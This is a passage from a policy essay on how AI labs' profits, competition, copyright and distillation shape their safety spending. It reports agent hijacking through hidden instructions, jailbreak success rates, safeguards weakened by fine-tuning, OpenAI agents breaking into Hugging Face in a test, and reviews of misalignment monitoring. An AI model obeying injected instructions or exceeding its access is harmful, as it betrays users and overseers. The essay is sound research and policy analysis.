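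Their main doubt is whether buyers can tell how safe a product is. Airline passengers can't inspect aviation software, and most customers can't inspect a neural network. A buyer who can't compare the risks won't pay more for the safer product, so a lab gains little from supplying it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a theoretical market in which one lab sells its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies suffer when the chatbot makes a mistake, and both they and the lab can pay for more safety training.

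Competing agencies each invest in safety partly to take customers from one another, so together they invest more than would maximise their joint profit. But competition also reduces each agency's sales, which makes safety worth less to it. Suppose the agencies' services are moderately similar and doubling safety data halves the cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, each of five agencies would then aim for about 50% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit, but about 17% less than if there were only two agencies.

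In Tsoy's model, the lab doesn't pay for accidents but can charge more for a safer service. It bargains with each agency separately and gets only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little in safety, though it tends to invest more when its bargaining position is stronger. This is a better argument for large profits than the claim that labs will spend spare cash on safety, because here the lab invests to earn a return. By the same reasoning, distillation looks harmful, because cheap copies would limit what the lab could charge for a safer model.

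Tsoy's model has only one lab, so it doesn't show whether rival labs would compete on safety, and it excludes catastrophic risks. It applies to everyday faults that customers notice. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that AI firms' commercial strategies may also create more or less demand for safety and security. A rule against owning AI outputs favours selling office and programming services over selling pictures, and a bank that connects a model to its own systems probably cares more about security than someone making a birthday card.

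### Accidents that hurt other people

The contest also leaves out harm to anyone who isn't a lab or a customer. Suppose a month of tests costs a lab $5 million in lost sales and reduces the chance of an accident costing $100 million by ten percentage points. The tests save $10 million on average, so they are worth doing. But if strangers would bear 80% of the loss, the tests save the lab only $2 million, so it skips them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made without a person's consent, which harm someone who never used the product.

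Legal liability can make a lab count these losses. In the example, the lab would run the tests if it had to pay more than half the cost of an accident. *The Suicide Region* (2025) argues that a race to AGI can stop only if the firms bear the cost of ruin, and derives the liability needed to make waiting worthwhile. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability works poorly for the largest disasters and for small labs. Profits therefore also make liability more effective, since a rich lab has more to lose in court.

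Regulators, rather than buyers, can decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drug companies compete hard to be first but rarely skimp on safety, because regulators demand extensive tests before a drug goes on sale and doctors, patients and insurers prefer proven medicines. Most AI products need no such approval, but if AI labs faced a similar test, lower profits might lead them to launch fewer models without making each one less safe.

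### Unequal labs and foreign rivals

Real labs aren't identical. In an online comment, Dafoe described competitive pressure as the amount by which extra investment raises a firm's chance of winning. The pressure is strongest when rivals are level and vanishes when one is so far ahead or behind that more effort makes no difference. Armstrong and colleagues get a similar result when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level then equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so a lab with a big enough lead can be completely safe.

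A licence rule that entrenched one lab might therefore reduce risk, and a rule that helped a close second catch up might increase it. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single lab makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete, but that a small subsidy can make disaster more likely. Their model assumes a fixed set of labs and leaves out other dangers of one company being in control.

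Labs that fall behind may also behave less safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this pattern among participants in a short, simplified race. The finding came from an unplanned analysis, and the risks fell on the players, not on outsiders.

Foreign rivals matter because they may not face the same copyright rules. Suppose the two labs in the earlier contest for a prize of 100 are American and Chinese, and licences make each step of progress cost the American lab 20% more. The American lab's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 45%, and its expected profit falls from 25 to 20.7. The Chinese lab's expected profit rises to 29.8. Each lab spends 24.8 on racing, almost as much as before.

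A 20% increase is far more than labs now pay for data, yet it hardly slows the race and mostly moves profit from one lab to the other. If profits pay for safety, the American lab has less to spend on it and the Chinese lab has more, which helps only if the Chinese lab chooses to spend the extra money on safety. RAND, a research organisation, modelled an international race to AGI and expects incentives to keep favouring acceleration.

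## What labs' conduct shows about money and safety

No study has measured how a copyright ruling changes what a lab spends on safety. Doing so would require safety budgets from several labs over several years, and labs publish almost none of this data. Outsiders can see a few figures on computing power and staff, the reasons labs give for changing their plans, and the results of independent tests.

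### Disclosed budgets

In September 2026, Anthropic published estimates of its computing use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Gan's race model assumed 5% for safety, which is close to Anthropic's figure for that week.

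Anthropic's accounts don't separate research computing from the computing that serves customers. If research took half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a 6% share for safety would be about $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. On that assumption, the *Bartz* settlement cost more than a year of safety computing. The settlement probably didn't reduce that computing, because Anthropic had far more cash than it needed to pay the authors.

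Some of the 6% may also earn money. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic said it keeps its safety research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. That fits Tsoy's argument that labs invest in safety when customers will pay for it. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a charitable fund, subject to shareholders' approval, and its board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The fund ties charitable spending to the company's success, but the example Anthropic gave was help for workers who lose out to AI, not safety.

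OpenAI has disclosed an estimate that monitoring its models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computing power those models use to generate their output, as Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. The added computing grows with the amount of activity a lab monitors, so it works more like a royalty than a flat fee.

Staff numbers are harder to find, but Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety. Counts of published papers are a poor guide to how a lab divides its effort because, as commenters on the forum post *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out, labs rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable.

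### Why labs change their plans

Labs have cited competition when loosening their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI may now relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

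OpenAI was making large losses while Anthropic's sales were growing quickly, but both companies gave the reason the contest models would predict, that a rival gains when a lab holds back. Neither blamed a shortage of money.

The same two companies have also slowed down. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The next month OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause lasted two weeks for the models closest to release, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when Liu wrote on 19 August. At the time, OpenAI's operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and investors were complaining that its revenue was growing too slowly.

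On 30 November, in the month it raised $81 billion from public investors, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training, the text-prediction stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend (Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

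A long enough delay can cost more than a copyright settlement. Anthropic sells about $1.3 billion of services a week. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, arriving six weeks late would cost about $780 million, roughly half of what the company paid to settle *Bartz*. Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's October filing as ruling out a slowdown on its own. The delay shows that the company will slow down for at least a few weeks, though OpenAI announced a similar step within hours.

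Security incidents and the speed of recent progress explain the timing better than either company's profits do, so these cases don't support a simple rule that rich labs are careful and poor labs are reckless. OpenAI may have had other motives. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Online critics quoted by Liu suggested that labs could use safety pauses to explain away disappointing training runs, and outsiders can't easily check.

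Anthropic's concern about its weights suggests that weak copyright may give labs a reason to spend more on security, even though lost profit could reduce their safety spending. Copyright in weights is doubtful, so a lab has to keep them secret to earn money from them. The security that protects this income also makes it harder for a criminal or a hostile government to steal a dangerous model.

### Safeguards or limited ability?

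METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews labs' safety claims, has examined Anthropic's assessments of its own models three times in 2026. Each time it broadly agreed that the risk was low, but was much less satisfied with Anthropic's reasons.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It based its agreement on later signs that the model could not do such research. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

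The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to be able to do much covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training than Anthropic did, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report.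 Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

If the risk is low because models have limited ability, a copyright ruling that cost Anthropic a billion dollars would barely change today's risk, even if the company cut its safety budget by the full amount. Safeguards will matter more as models improve, and that may happen soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

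### Agreeing to slow down

Labs could ease the pressure on each other by slowing down together. In July 2026, senior employees of several labs signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan for doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would try to reach a wider agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei thought competition for customers could cause a race to the bottom, and warned that some coordination between labs would be "legally challenging"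 without government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. They claim that the public exchange was part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a lab slowing down on its own or asking Congress for regulation.

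The plaintiffs have to prove that an agreement existed. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and executives who praise an essay on social media have not obviously agreed to anything. But if the labs did sign a pact, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers said price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. A shared testing standard would be much easier to defend than a shared limit on how good anyone's model may be.

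Antitrust law may prevent publishers from jointly setting a price for training data, and labs from agreeing on how fast to use it.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. By the end of November both companies were focusing more on legislation. Amodei wanted the government to block new models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, and OpenAI proposed a similar condition. A law would avoid the antitrust problem because the government, not the companies, would set the limit.

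Not everyone trusts the motives behind these proposals. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning. A pause that froze everyone's position would suit the leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top" in which other labs copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works better if Anthropic leads, but admits that a strong leader also speeds up the field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who regularly criticises the company, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it has sometimes done the right thing at substantial cost, but still thinks its safety culture is inadequate.

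OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. On that view, a copyright rule that removed a few competitors would have a downside even if it slowed the AI race.

### Lawsuits and secret training data

Copyright may affect safety without changing anyone's profits. A lab that publishes a list of its training data gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, so it has a reason to keep the list secret. Secrecy also hampers safety research. For example, a good score on a safety test might show only that the model had seen the test in its training data. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, similarly writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether labs' training simply taught their models to do well on alignment tests.

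Meta's history fits this explanation. In February 2023 it named Books3 among the sources for its first Llama model. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* cited that disclosure when they sued in July. Later that month Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only in general terms.

Competition explains the secrecy at least as well as copyright does. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, six months before the Authors Guild sued it, citing competition and safety. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, for a reason unrelated to copyright. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes that reason, which was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

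*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), part of a yearly series from Stanford and other universities, is a rough measure of how much developers disclose, scored out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had added new questions and companies, so the fall exaggerates any change in behaviour. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Companies have scored poorly on training data since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* began, including in 2025. In 2023 and 2024 they disclosed especially little about copyright and licences, as we would expect if they were trying to avoid lawsuits. But Stanford HAI reports that they were just as secretive about computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have, which copyright gives them no obvious reason to hide.

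The rankings don't follow the pattern of lawsuits either. Among the six companies that appeared in the index in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place to fifth and sixth, while Anthropic rose to second, although copyright owners sued all three during that period. Lawsuits may still make labs more careful about what they publish on data, but they can't explain most of the secrecy.

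Court documents also revealed much of what the public knows about Anthropic's and Meta's pirated books, and the *Bartz* settlement produced a list of titles. Outside researchers would learn more from a licensing system in which labs had to report what they used so that owners could get paid. A ruling that training is fair use would remove one reason for secrecy, but labs would still want to hide useful data from their rivals.

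### Do copied models leave out the safety work?

A developer that trains on answers from another lab's model, a practice called distillation, can choose which abilities to copy. It may collect thousands of programming solutions and no examples of the model refusing a dangerous request. It also can't copy safeguards outside the model, such as filters that check users' messages or staff who investigate suspicious accounts. If copying works this way, distillation could spread a frontier lab's abilities without its precautions.

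In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared four American models with three from DeepSeek, which American officials accuse of distilling US models. DeepSeek's models were less capable, especially at software engineering and security tasks. They were also far easier to hijack, meaning that instructions hidden in a web page or email could make an AI agent abandon its user's task. When testers used publicly available tricks for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95–100% of tests and the American models in 5–12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

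DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model, had much the same weakness. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that it was about eight months behind the frontier in ability, but Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that its safeguards failed almost completely under deliberate attack.

These tests measured how safe the models were, but they don't show why the models differed. DeepSeek may have put less work into safeguards, and it could have done so without ever seeing an answer from ChatGPT. One of the American models in the 2025 comparison was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so open release alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But users who have the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, which is much harder when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

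CAISI's comparison also has limits. Its testers ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without any filters DeepSeek might add to its own service, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through services their developers control. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American AI companies to lead, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation. Struppek and colleagues provide some for V4 Pro.

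Moonshot's Kimi fits the copying explanation less well. American officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Claude too, yet Kimi K2.6 scored almost the same as Claude on standard safety tests run by the cloud company Ubicloud. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra was also close, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind. Ubicloud has a commercial interest in open models, and the usual tests are now so easy for good models that they may hide differences. Still, the results suggest that a developer's own effort matters more than whether it copied. A model trained on copied answers might even learn some caution if those answers include refusals.

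In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Peter Henderson and colleagues found that training a safe model on ordinary, harmless instructions could make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Distillation is also further training, so a careless distiller could weaken a student model's existing safeguards without intending to. A direct test would train two copies of the same student, one on a frontier model's answers and one on similar material written by people, and compare how they respond to dangerous requests.

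Copyright could do little about this even if copying were the cause, because a lab almost certainly doesn't own its model's answers. A costly licence rule could make the problem slightly worse. If American labs raised their prices to cover licence fees that Chinese developers didn't pay, some customers would switch to cheaper models, some of which have weaker safeguards.
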